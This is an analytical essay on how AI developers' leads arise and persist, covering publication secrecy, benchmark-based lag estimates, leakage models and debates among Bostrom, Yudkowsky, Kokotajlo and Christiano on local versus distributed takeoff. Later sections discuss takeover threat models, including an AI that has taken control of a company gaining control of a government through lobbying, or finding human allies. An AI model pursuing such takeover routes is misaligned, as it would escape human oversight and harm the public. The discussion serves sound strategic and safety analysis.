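This could have happened in at least three ways. The agents might have found the system unaided, since it was in databases anyone could search. Somebody who knew the field might have pointed them toward it. Or the Copenhagen team's conversations with Claude might somehow have reached the project. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

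If Anthropic is right, the third explanation fails, but outsiders can't check whether it is. Records of the agents' searches and the instructions people gave them would help distinguish between the other two. Similar disputes will probably become more common, because scientists and engineers at many organizations now discuss unpublished work with models run by a few companies that also do research. When one of these companies announces a finding that a rival had discussed with its model, the rival has reason to suspect a leak, even if there wasn't one.

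This also makes it harder to use AI discoveries as evidence about how long secrets last. Rediscovery would look faster than it is if the idea for the enzyme system leaked but was counted as an independent discovery, and slower if it was discovered independently but counted as a leak.

### What AI developers no longer publish

OpenAI described the size, data and training of GPT-3 in some detail in 2020, but its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training data and the training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

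Google DeepMind, long known for publishing its research, has become more careful too. The Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (April 2025) that the company had introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers needed approval from more people before publishing. One researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now.

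A six-month publication delay protects a lead without requiring a permanent secret, much as the executives in the surveys relied on being first. If rivals need another three months to put a published method to use, Google DeepMind has up to nine months as its only user. That period is shorter if a rival finds the method independently or hires someone who knows it.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including the data and compute behind them and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The researchers changed many of the questions and the list of companies, so part of the drop may come from a harder test. IBM still scored 95, which suggests a company can disclose a great deal if it wants to,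 although IBM isn't trying to build the most capable models.

New laws in California and the European Union don't change this much, because neither makes a developer explain how it trained a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks but lets them redact trade secrets. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training material, but its template asks mainly for general descriptions and lists of large sources.

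Developers still publish some of what their models discover. Anthropic released its 3-SAT method in full, with a version that a computer can check. In the paper's abstract, it described the model that found the method only as "an internal research Claude model". Anyone can now study the algorithm, but a rival would gain much more from knowing how Anthropic trained the model.

Some developers, including several in China, still publish detailed papers and release model weights. A company that has stopped publishing can still read this work, which is one way Yudkowsky thought an agreement to share could fail. AI researchers shared their work out of habit, without a formal agreement, and each company that stops makes it less attractive for the others to continue.

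If the habit disappeared, every project would lose some of the progress it now gets from outside, so its own work would make up a larger share of its total. Suppose a developer produces 30 units of progress a year and gets another 70 from everyone else. If it loses half of the outside progress, its total falls from 100 to 65 and its own share rises from 30% to 46%. A private 50% improvement in its work still adds 15 units, but that now speeds the project up by 23% instead of 15%. All the developers would progress more slowly, but a private insight would put its holder proportionally further ahead.

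## How much of a lead AI developers hold now

A developer with better private methods should get higher scores than its rivals from the same training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such an advantage in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found one, but it mattered most among small models that performed well below the best ones.

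### The search for a secret sauce

Mertens and colleagues, who work at MIT, collected each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They calculated its training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens of training text. Then they fitted this equation to all the models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. β₀ is a constant, δ depends on when the model came out, ν depends on who developed it, and ε is the remainder specific to that model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which can keep rising while the score never passes 100%.

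They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. This would take a model from 50% to 69%, for example. The other terms convert into compute too. A term of size δ helps as much as multiplying the compute by

M = 10^(δ/β)

δ is 0.69 higher for models from the last nine months of the sample than for models from the first year, which makes M about 7.5. A score that took a given amount of compute in late 2024 would have taken about 7.5 times as much in early 2023. Mertens and colleagues attribute this gain to progress that all developers share.

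The same conversion turns each developer's ν into a measure of how efficiently it used compute, relative to small developers:

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3× |
| Meta | 4.8× |
| Google | 6.2× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× |
| Anthropic | 9× |
| OpenAI | 10× |
| xAI | 13× |
| 01.AI | 23× |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | about 61× |

The factor of 61 means a small developer would have needed 61 times as much compute to match a typical Microsoft or Nvidia model of the same date. It doesn't measure the gap between leading laboratories. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are within a factor of 1.7 of one another. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are very rough, because the sample seems to contain no more than three models from each. Going by its standard error, OpenAI's factor could be anything from 0.2 to about 550.

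Microsoft and Nvidia probably got some of their efficiency from larger models whose training compute the calculation leaves out. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining what was left on 94 billion tokens. Mertens and colleagues put Minitron's training compute at about 10^21.4 operations, which matches the retraining alone. A developer without a large model to start from couldn't have made Minitron with so little compute.

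Efficiency also varied a great deal within companies. After adjusting for each model's date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some models were experiments, and some specialize in subjects the exam doesn't cover. With this much variation, a company with a private method that doubled its efficiency would have trouble seeing the benefit in any one model.

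### Compute at the frontier

Compute contributed more than any other factor to the best models' scores. Mertens and colleagues took the top scorer from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the top scorer from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each score into the parts that the equation assigns to compute, shared progress, the developer and the individual model. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which they summarize as 80 to 90%.

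They also compared the first model from a major developer to score at least 15%, Google's Flan-UL2, with the smallest one to do so, Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table gives the change in log-odds from the earlier model to the later one:

| Source of the change | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
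| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Methods contribute little in the first column mainly because compute grew so much. On these figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, while shared progress gave a 7.5-fold gain. In the second column, the score rose slightly even though compute fell to a fiftieth. Shared progress and the developer's own advantage contributed about equally to that result.

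The 80 to 90% figure applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, and differences between developers account for 14 to 18%. Nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models.

Even for the best models, 80 to 90% may be too high. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. That is eight times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which xAI released several months later. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures depend on such estimates, and still found that compute was the main source of progress among the best models.

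The equation also assumes that a tenfold increase in compute helps equally at every scale. Fitting it only to the larger half of the major developers' models lowers β to 0.47. At that rate, 5,000 times the compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds, about two thirds of the total gain, and shared progress has the same effect as 51 times the compute, instead of 7.5 times. This estimate is also rough, because it uses only 61 models. Compute is the biggest factor in both versions, but shared progress may matter much more for the largest models than the main estimate implies.

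Private insights are even harder to find in these numbers. A developer's ν combines the effects of its methods, data, engineering and any stronger models it learned from. New insights are especially hard to detect because ν is fixed over the whole period. If a company had discovered a powerful method in mid-2024, most of the benefit would have shown up in ε for its later models, as if it were peculiar to each of them.

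Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models such as o1 because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included ten of them as a check, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Every model in the sample was public, so the results don't reflect any method that a company used only in unreleased models.

### Leads measured in months

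Other researchers measure leads by how long followers take to catch up. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the last date when the best closed model then available was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

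This test favors the open models. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The open models were eight points behind on average. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain takes nearly seven months. The same scores therefore give a lag of four to seven months, depending on the method.

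Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier and scored 153.5.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other comparisons, and Epoch AI has measured the gap between American and Chinese models in the same way:

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed, overall | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
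| Open behind closed, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open behind closed, visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open behind closed, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese behind American, overall | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the comparisons overlap. Every model that has led the index since 2023 was American.

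Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. And the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

Gaps can look smaller as percentages, but a gap of a few percent can still take a follower half a year to close. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. Epoch AI's eight-point gap would be only about 5%, since the best model at the end of that period scored about 159.

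### How release dates mislead

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI gave it 174 points, five more than the previous best. Anthropic's lead that week was substantial, about four months at a rate of 14 points a year. On 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's new model as the top two on the index, and they were roughly tied.

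OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out, because it can't have done four months' work in eight days. The apparent lead therefore mostly reflected which company released first.

Staggered releases would produce apparent leads even between identical developers. Suppose two developers both improve by 14 points a year and release a model every four months, with their releases two months apart. Each new model would score 2.3 points more than the other developer's latest, so whichever developer released most recently would appear two months ahead, even though neither is.

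Google's releases that autumn similarly made its rivals' lead look larger than it was. In early September its new Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157. Less than six weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, a gain that would normally take nearly eight months (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google makes its Flash models to be fast and cheap, so the earlier score was a poor measure of its best work, and its partners had Argon two weeks before the public did. By late October the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three points of one another, which is less than three months' progress.

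A developer can also hide a real lead by holding a model back. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It later launched Fable 5, which it called a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. It then temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The suspension took Anthropic's strongest models off the market without changing what the company knew.

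Safeguards can lower a public model's score too. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, outsiders couldn't test Mythos 5, and when the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks to an older model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newer pair as one underlying model. The public version has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organizations have to apply for access to the other.

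To measure one developer's lead over another, we would need to know when each first had its model working, but developers rarely publish those dates. If two models come out on the same day with the same score, but one company finished its model five months before release and the other two months before, the first company is three months ahead. The 3-SAT refutations of October 2026 provide rare evidence about unreleased models, and they suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic were close to each other, at least in mathematics.

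The index isn't precise enough to establish small leads. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* initially reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, Epoch AI's scores for the same models were 169 and 166. The three-point rise in GPT-6 Astra's score is as large as its October lead and equals about two and a half months' progress at the usual rate.

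Who leads also depends on the test. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work but found it weak at software engineering. Lee had found a similar split between the earlier models, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering, by 167 to 164. For a company that wants AI to speed up its own research, a lead in software engineering is probably more useful than an equal lead in mathematics.

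### Chips after a leak

A follower that obtains a leader's method still needs chips to use it. Methods and chips are complements, meaning that each is worth more to someone who has more of the other. In Mertens and colleagues' fitted equation, a model's score depends on M × C, where M is the method's efficiency and C is the amount of compute, so doubling the efficiency has the same effect on the score as doubling the compute.

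Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, plus a secret method that makes it 7.5 times as efficient, so it has 75 times as much effective compute. If the leader's model scores 90% on the exam, the follower's scores 67%. Then the whole method leaks, and the follower uses it just as effectively as the leader does. The follower's score rises to 80% and stops there, because it still has a tenth of the leader's compute. Part of the gain from the method therefore stays with the leader even after the follower has learned all of it.

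A leak helps the follower less if the method works best at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the older design roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. A leader with ten times the follower's compute would therefore gain about twice as much from such an insight, even if the follower knew the whole method. The follower might also have trouble telling whether it had copied the method correctly, since the only real test may be a training run it can't afford.

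The complementarity between insights and compute can also work against the discoverer. If a small laboratory makes a major discovery and it leaks to a company with ten times as many chips, the laboratory will probably end up behind. Mertens and colleagues therefore doubt that any company or country can keep a dominant position in AI without better access to compute than its rivals.

Epoch AI's figures for individual models suggest that chips are not the whole explanation. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, and Alibaba released a new version of a reasoning model called Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the Alibaba model 4.8 × 10^24, about a hundredth as much. Yet Grok 4 scored 147.4 and the Alibaba model 145.8, a lead equal to about six weeks of progress at the usual rate.

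Epoch AI labels the estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and Alibaba may also have tuned its model to public benchmarks or benefited from distillation. But even if xAI's real compute advantage was only twentyfold, Alibaba, a well-run follower with few chips, got surprisingly close. Developers also need compute for experiments, serving customers and running AI systems that do research, and a shortage may hurt a follower more in those areas than its benchmark scores suggest.

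### Followers on a fixed budget

The barrier that chips create falls over time because hardware gets cheaper and shared methods improve. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026), Fogelson, Brown and colleagues worked out what this means for developers who never increase their spending on training, while the leaders' spending grows exponentially. They build on an earlier argument that these developers' models, which they call "meek", will eventually catch up.

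Let g be the yearly improvement from cheaper hardware and better methods, which both sides enjoy, and let i be the yearly growth in the leader's own use of compute. Starting from the same C₀, after t years the follower has the equivalent of g^t C₀ and the leader (ig)^t C₀. If a model's error falls as a power of compute, as researchers have found for language models, the gap between the two is

A(g^t C₀)^(−α) − A((ig)^t C₀)^(−α)

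Suppose that g and i are both 4, and that halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, a rough figure that Fogelson and colleagues use for language models. Set both developers' error at 1 to begin with:

| Years | Leader's compute advantage | Follower's error | Leader's error | Difference | Follower's error ÷ leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 64× | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
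| 10 | A million | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| 20 | A trillion | 0.014 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 72 |

The follower loses ground for about three years and then catches up if the gap is measured as a difference, but it keeps falling further behind if the gap is measured as a ratio. Both measures are valid, and which one to use depends on what people want the AI to do.

Suppose a model has probability ε of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. The longest task it has an even chance of completing is then about 0.69/ε steps. If better training cuts ε from 1% to 0.5%, the model's success rate on ten-step tasks rises only from 90% to 95%, but the length of task it can complete half the time doubles from about 69 steps to 138. Customers who want AI to finish projects that take months will keep paying for the leading model, even though those who need only ten-step tasks will soon stop caring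 which model is better.

Fogelson and colleagues proved a general version of this. The gap eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions that a model gets right. If the measure has no ceiling and grows fairly regularly, the gap closes only if that growth is slower than log log C, which is extremely slow. AI research seems closer to the case without a ceiling, since being able to delegate projects eight times as long would be a real advantage, though some parts of research may need only a fixed level of skill. And in a contest where only the best model is rewarded, the leader wins even if the gap is tiny.

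They apply the same reasoning to restrictions on chip exports. For abilities with a ceiling, the restrictions delay a rival but don't stop it, as long as the rival's hardware and methods keep improving exponentially. A country trying to keep a rival permanently below a fixed danger threshold, such as reliable help with a cyberattack, could not rely on these restrictions alone.

The model assumes that better hardware and methods benefit everyone equally. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge, citing the study of secret sauce, that leading companies may keep some innovations to themselves, in which case followers would improve more slowly. In the example, if secrecy cut the follower's g from 4 to 2, the follower would need ten years instead of five to get the equivalent of a thousand times its present compute. It would still eventually catch up on measures with a ceiling, unless shared progress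 stopped altogether, but the leader would have five more years to use its advantage.

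## From lead time to a local or distributed takeoff

A lead of a few months could grow until one project has outgrown everyone else, or it could stay at a few months for as long as the race lasts. The outcome depends mainly on how much faster the leader does research than its closest follower, and on how quickly the follower learns what the leader knows.

### A small model of leads and leaks

The following model is an illustration, and none of its numbers come from measurements of real developers. Let R be the leader's stock of knowledge divided by the follower's, so that R = 1 means they are level. Each project's own research makes its knowledge grow at a steady rate, and d is the leader's rate minus the follower's. The follower also absorbs part of the gap through leakage, at a rate m. If both projects stopped their own research, m = 1 a year would close about 63% of the gap in a year,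 and m = 0.25 would close 22%. The lead then changes according to

rate of change of ln R = d − m(R − 1)

Leakage gets stronger as the gap grows, because there is more to learn from the leader. It eventually cancels the leader's advantage, and the lead settles at

R = 1 + d/m

With d = 0.5 a year, the leader ends up with 1.5 times the follower's knowledge if m = 1, and with 3 times if m = 0.25. After that the lead stops growing, even though the leader remains better at research.

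Yudkowsky's compounding requires something more, which is that a bigger lead makes the leader's advantage bigger too. Suppose d = f(R − 1), where f measures the strength of this feedback. The equation becomes

rate of change of ln R = (f − m)(R − 1)

Any lead shrinks if m is larger than f and keeps growing if f is larger than m, though it may take years to look dangerous. With f = 0.5 and m = 0.25, a project that starts 10% ahead is only 46% ahead after five years, but after nine it has seven times the follower's knowledge. The equation gives an infinite lead in the tenth year, which only means that something it leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would matter by then.

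Real leaders probably have some advantages that depend on their lead and others that don't, such as a bigger budget. With a constant advantage of 0.5 and m = 1, the lead settles at 1.5 if there is no feedback, at 2 if f = 0.5, and at 6 if f = 0.9. A lead can therefore become very large without growing without limit.

Followers may also get worse at absorbing knowledge as they fall behind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares them to a racing cyclist who drops so far back that the riders ahead no longer shelter him from the wind. To model this, suppose leakage adds at most m to the follower's growth rate, so the leakage term becomes m(1 − 1/R). With d = 0.5, the lead settles at 2 if m = 1 and at 6 if m = 0.6. If m is 0.5 or less, the lead keeps growing, even without feedback.

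Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a similar model for two countries, with the follower six months behind. Each month, leakage closes about a tenth of the remaining gap in capability, and the follower also does some research of its own. At first, leakage supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because leakage shrinks as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Gan took the six and 12 months from an AI Futures Project scenario and chose the rates to reproduce them, so the 81% follows from those assumptions and isn't a measurement.

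In both models, leakage can bring a follower close to the leader, but the follower can overtake the leader only by doing better research.

### The same lag at a faster pace

People usually measure AI leads in months. If a follower stays exactly six months behind and knowledge doubles n times a year, the leader has 2^(n/2) times as much knowledge as the follower. That ratio is 1.4 at one doubling a year and 32 at ten.

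A lag needn't stay fixed when research speeds up, however. Suppose the follower's own research makes its knowledge grow at a rate of 0.5 a year and the leader's at 1, so that d is again 0.5. Once the lead has settled, the lag in years is ln R divided by the leader's growth rate. The table shows what happens if everyone's research becomes ten times as fast:

| | Leakage rate (m) | Leader's knowledge ÷ follower's | Lag |
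|---|---|---|---|
| Present speed | 1 | 1.5 | 5 months |
| Research ten times as fast, leakage unchanged | 1 | 6 | 2 months |
| Research and leakage both ten times as fast | 10 | 1.5 | 15 days |

In the middle row, the follower's gap in time shrinks while its gap in knowledge grows, so two observers could disagree about whether the lead has grown, depending on which gap they measure.

Which measure matters depends on what the leader wants to do. Two months is too short to build a chip factory, however clever the designers are. But if the leader can use its advantage entirely through software, for example in a cyberattack, the ratio matters more because two months may be enough.

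### Bostrom's comparison with past races

As *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other resources that is large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. To judge whether the first project to take off would get one, he compared the likely length of a takeoff with the lags between rivals in six strategic technologies of the twentieth century:

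| Technology | Approximate lag between the first and second country |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months |

If a takeoff lasts only hours, days or weeks, even a one-month lag is enough for the leader to finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. For takeoffs in between, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

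Two projects' takeoffs can also overlap and still leave the projects far apart. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. After nine months, the AI reaches what he calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. In the terms used earlier, its own share of progress passes one half. It reaches strong superintelligence three months later. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

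In one of his simple growth models, an AI's capacity doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and just under 18 months after the crossover, capacity has grown a thousandfold. A rival on the same path but six months behind would by then have grown less than fourfold since its own crossover, so the leader would be about 260 times as capable.

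This calculation leaves out leakage by assuming that both AIs follow the same curve and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. The historical lags do include leakage, since Soviet spies helped with the fission bomb, but they come from races between two superpowers that had to build large physical systems. Three of the six lags were four months or less, which is close to recent gaps between AI developers. Bostrom's argument is strong for a takeoff of days, but if the takeoff lasts a year or more, the result depends on how much leaks out in that time.

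### Kokotajlo's argument for a gradual takeoff

Christiano expected AI to transform the world more gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that pace but argued that one project might still be able to take over. He put the chance at 30% or more.

His argument starts with the claim that, at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If future progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead would have then.

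A project can build such a lead even if the others together discover far more innovations. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use all the public innovations plus the private ones it has hoarded, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most to work with.

He also doubted that leaks would speed up as much as research, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He didn't think a project would have to sell its innovations to survive either, since DeepMind had gone years without making a profit.

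Kokotajlo imagined a leading company that stops publishing when it is a year ahead and whose lead then shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if change is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year mark only if change were at least 60 times as fast.

He found a bigger mistake himself. In January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project hoards all its ideas, the projects are like identical cars accelerating one after another onto a highway. The distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If most ideas are public, the lead in time shrinks as research speeds up.

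Suppose a leader gains 100 new ideas a year, of which 90 are public and 10 are its own secrets. The follower gains only the 90 public ones, so a leader with 270 secret ideas is three years ahead. If all these rates then rise tenfold, after two years the leader has 470 secret ideas, but the follower gains 900 ideas a year, so the lead has shrunk to about six months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the twentieth century.

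He still thought that a company might succeed if it made 30% of the relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The same arithmetic can test this. The table shows how long a leader that starts three years ahead would need to build a lead worth 30 years at the old pace:

| Share of its new ideas that the leader keeps secret | At the old pace | At 10 times the pace | At 100 times the pace |
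|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 243 years | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 63 years | 6.3 years | 8 months |

The table is based on two assumptions that favor the leader: nothing leaks, and the follower has no secrets of its own. It also leaves out any speedup from secret ideas in the leader's research, which would shorten all the times. Under these assumptions, a 30% share is enough near the top of Christiano's range of speeds, but near the bottom the takeoff would have to last more than six years.

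Several readers thought Kokotajlo had conceded too much. One suggested that leaking and spying depend on social habits, which may not speed up with technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help enough. Another asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and he answered "Maybe." A third distinguished an advantage across many capabilities from an overwhelming advantage in one important capability, which a project might gain without leading in much else.

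Kokotajlo said the correction had overturned his argument. He wrote that, to the extent that progress is spread among many projects, a strong automatic force works against any one of them gaining a decisive advantage.

### Yudkowsky's two extremes

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked why the most advanced country isn't pulling further and further ahead if knowledge leads to more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. In 2013 China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. This corresponds to a high value of m in the model.

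He then described two opposite ways an intelligence explosion could go:

| | Extremely local | Extremely global |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to trade them freely |
| Research | Leading projects keep most of it secret | Selling an innovation pays better than hoarding it |
| Number of projects | Few | Many |
| Main source of an AI's improvement | The AI itself | The world economy and published research |
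| Size of leads | A late spike turns even a seven-day lead into a gulf | Small throughout, as laggards catch up |
| Outcome | One AI can restrict all the others | A lot of trade and no global coordination |

Yudkowsky pointed out that these features don't have to go together. In 2026, AI designs are similar, as in the global extreme, but the leading projects are few and secretive, as in the local one.

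Yudkowsky leaned toward the local extreme, mostly because he expected an AI to gain so much from improving itself that the other factors would hardly matter. As a deliberately implausible example, he imagined a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone discovers it. No rival would happen to discover it in the same five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it. In the model, this corresponds to an f so large that no realistic m could offset it.

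He came to take the global extreme more seriously because chess programs improved faster after their developers began sharing code, and because Hanson argued that AI designs would converge. He also thought that policy might decide the outcome if conditions fell between the extremes.

### Why Hanson and Christiano expect many participants

Hanson thinks progress comes from many small, widely shared innovations, which in the model means a small d and a large m. Muehlhauser quotes him as writing in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about brain emulations, that a local explosion looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". Hanson added that proposals for new high-level designs were becoming rarer.

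Christiano emphasized the size of the leading project. R compares the leader with its nearest rival, but in a local takeoff one project outgrows the rest of the world combined. Suppose output is proportional to knowledge multiplied by resources, and everyone else has the follower's level of knowledge. Then a project with 1% of the world's resources needs 99 times the follower's knowledge to match everyone else combined. A project with 10% needs 9 times, and one with 30% needs 2.3 times.

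He made a similar calculation in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a company that became economically dominant was much more likely to have its property seized than to seize everyone else's.

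Others in the discussion thought a smaller advantage could be enough, citing Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. But both had many local allies, and the diseases they brought killed huge numbers of their opponents. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could find human allies too.

Christiano allowed for one exception. If AI research suddenly turned out to be far more valuable than anyone had realized, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely, because investors would normally see it coming and bid up the price of those resources. Investors now seem to be doing so. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers deploy more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program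 combined. This makes a surprise less likely, but it also means the leading companies start with much more than a billion dollars.

Christiano also disputed Kokotajlo's claim that a project could afford to hoard its technology. A company that sells its technology can spend the income on more research, so one that refuses to sell should fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support a project for years. But in an extremely fast-growing economy, even a rich investor could soon be poor compared with companies that had been selling. Kokotajlo accepted that this would shrink a hoarder's lead. He thought a government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project.

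By the end, Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo thought a company, or an AI that had taken control of one, might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it.

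### What AI researchers would change

AI that can do AI research affects every quantity in the model, and not always in the leader's favor:

| | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's constant advantage (d) | Having more chips to run AI researchers on | Rivals buying as many chips |
| Feedback from the lead (f) | AI doing more of the research, with the best models available only to the leader | Good ideas getting harder to find, slow experiments, tasks AI can't do |
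| Leakage (m) | Rivals' AI working out methods from papers, products and stolen files | Fewer people knowing the methods, and strong models that outsiders can't query |

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, assuming running costs are similar to today's. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. Chan's co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

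How much such a workforce would speed up progress depends on whether it grows faster than the research gets harder. Chan and colleagues measure this by the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, based on past progress. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

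This acceleration would widen the gap between two projects even if the lag stayed the same. Suppose knowledge doubles once a year before full automation, and the follower goes through the same acceleration six months after the leader. In the simplest growth curve that fits the estimate, the doubling rate after t years is 1/(1 − t/1.67) times its starting value. The leader has 1.4 times the follower's knowledge when its acceleration starts, and about 5 times as much a year and a half later.

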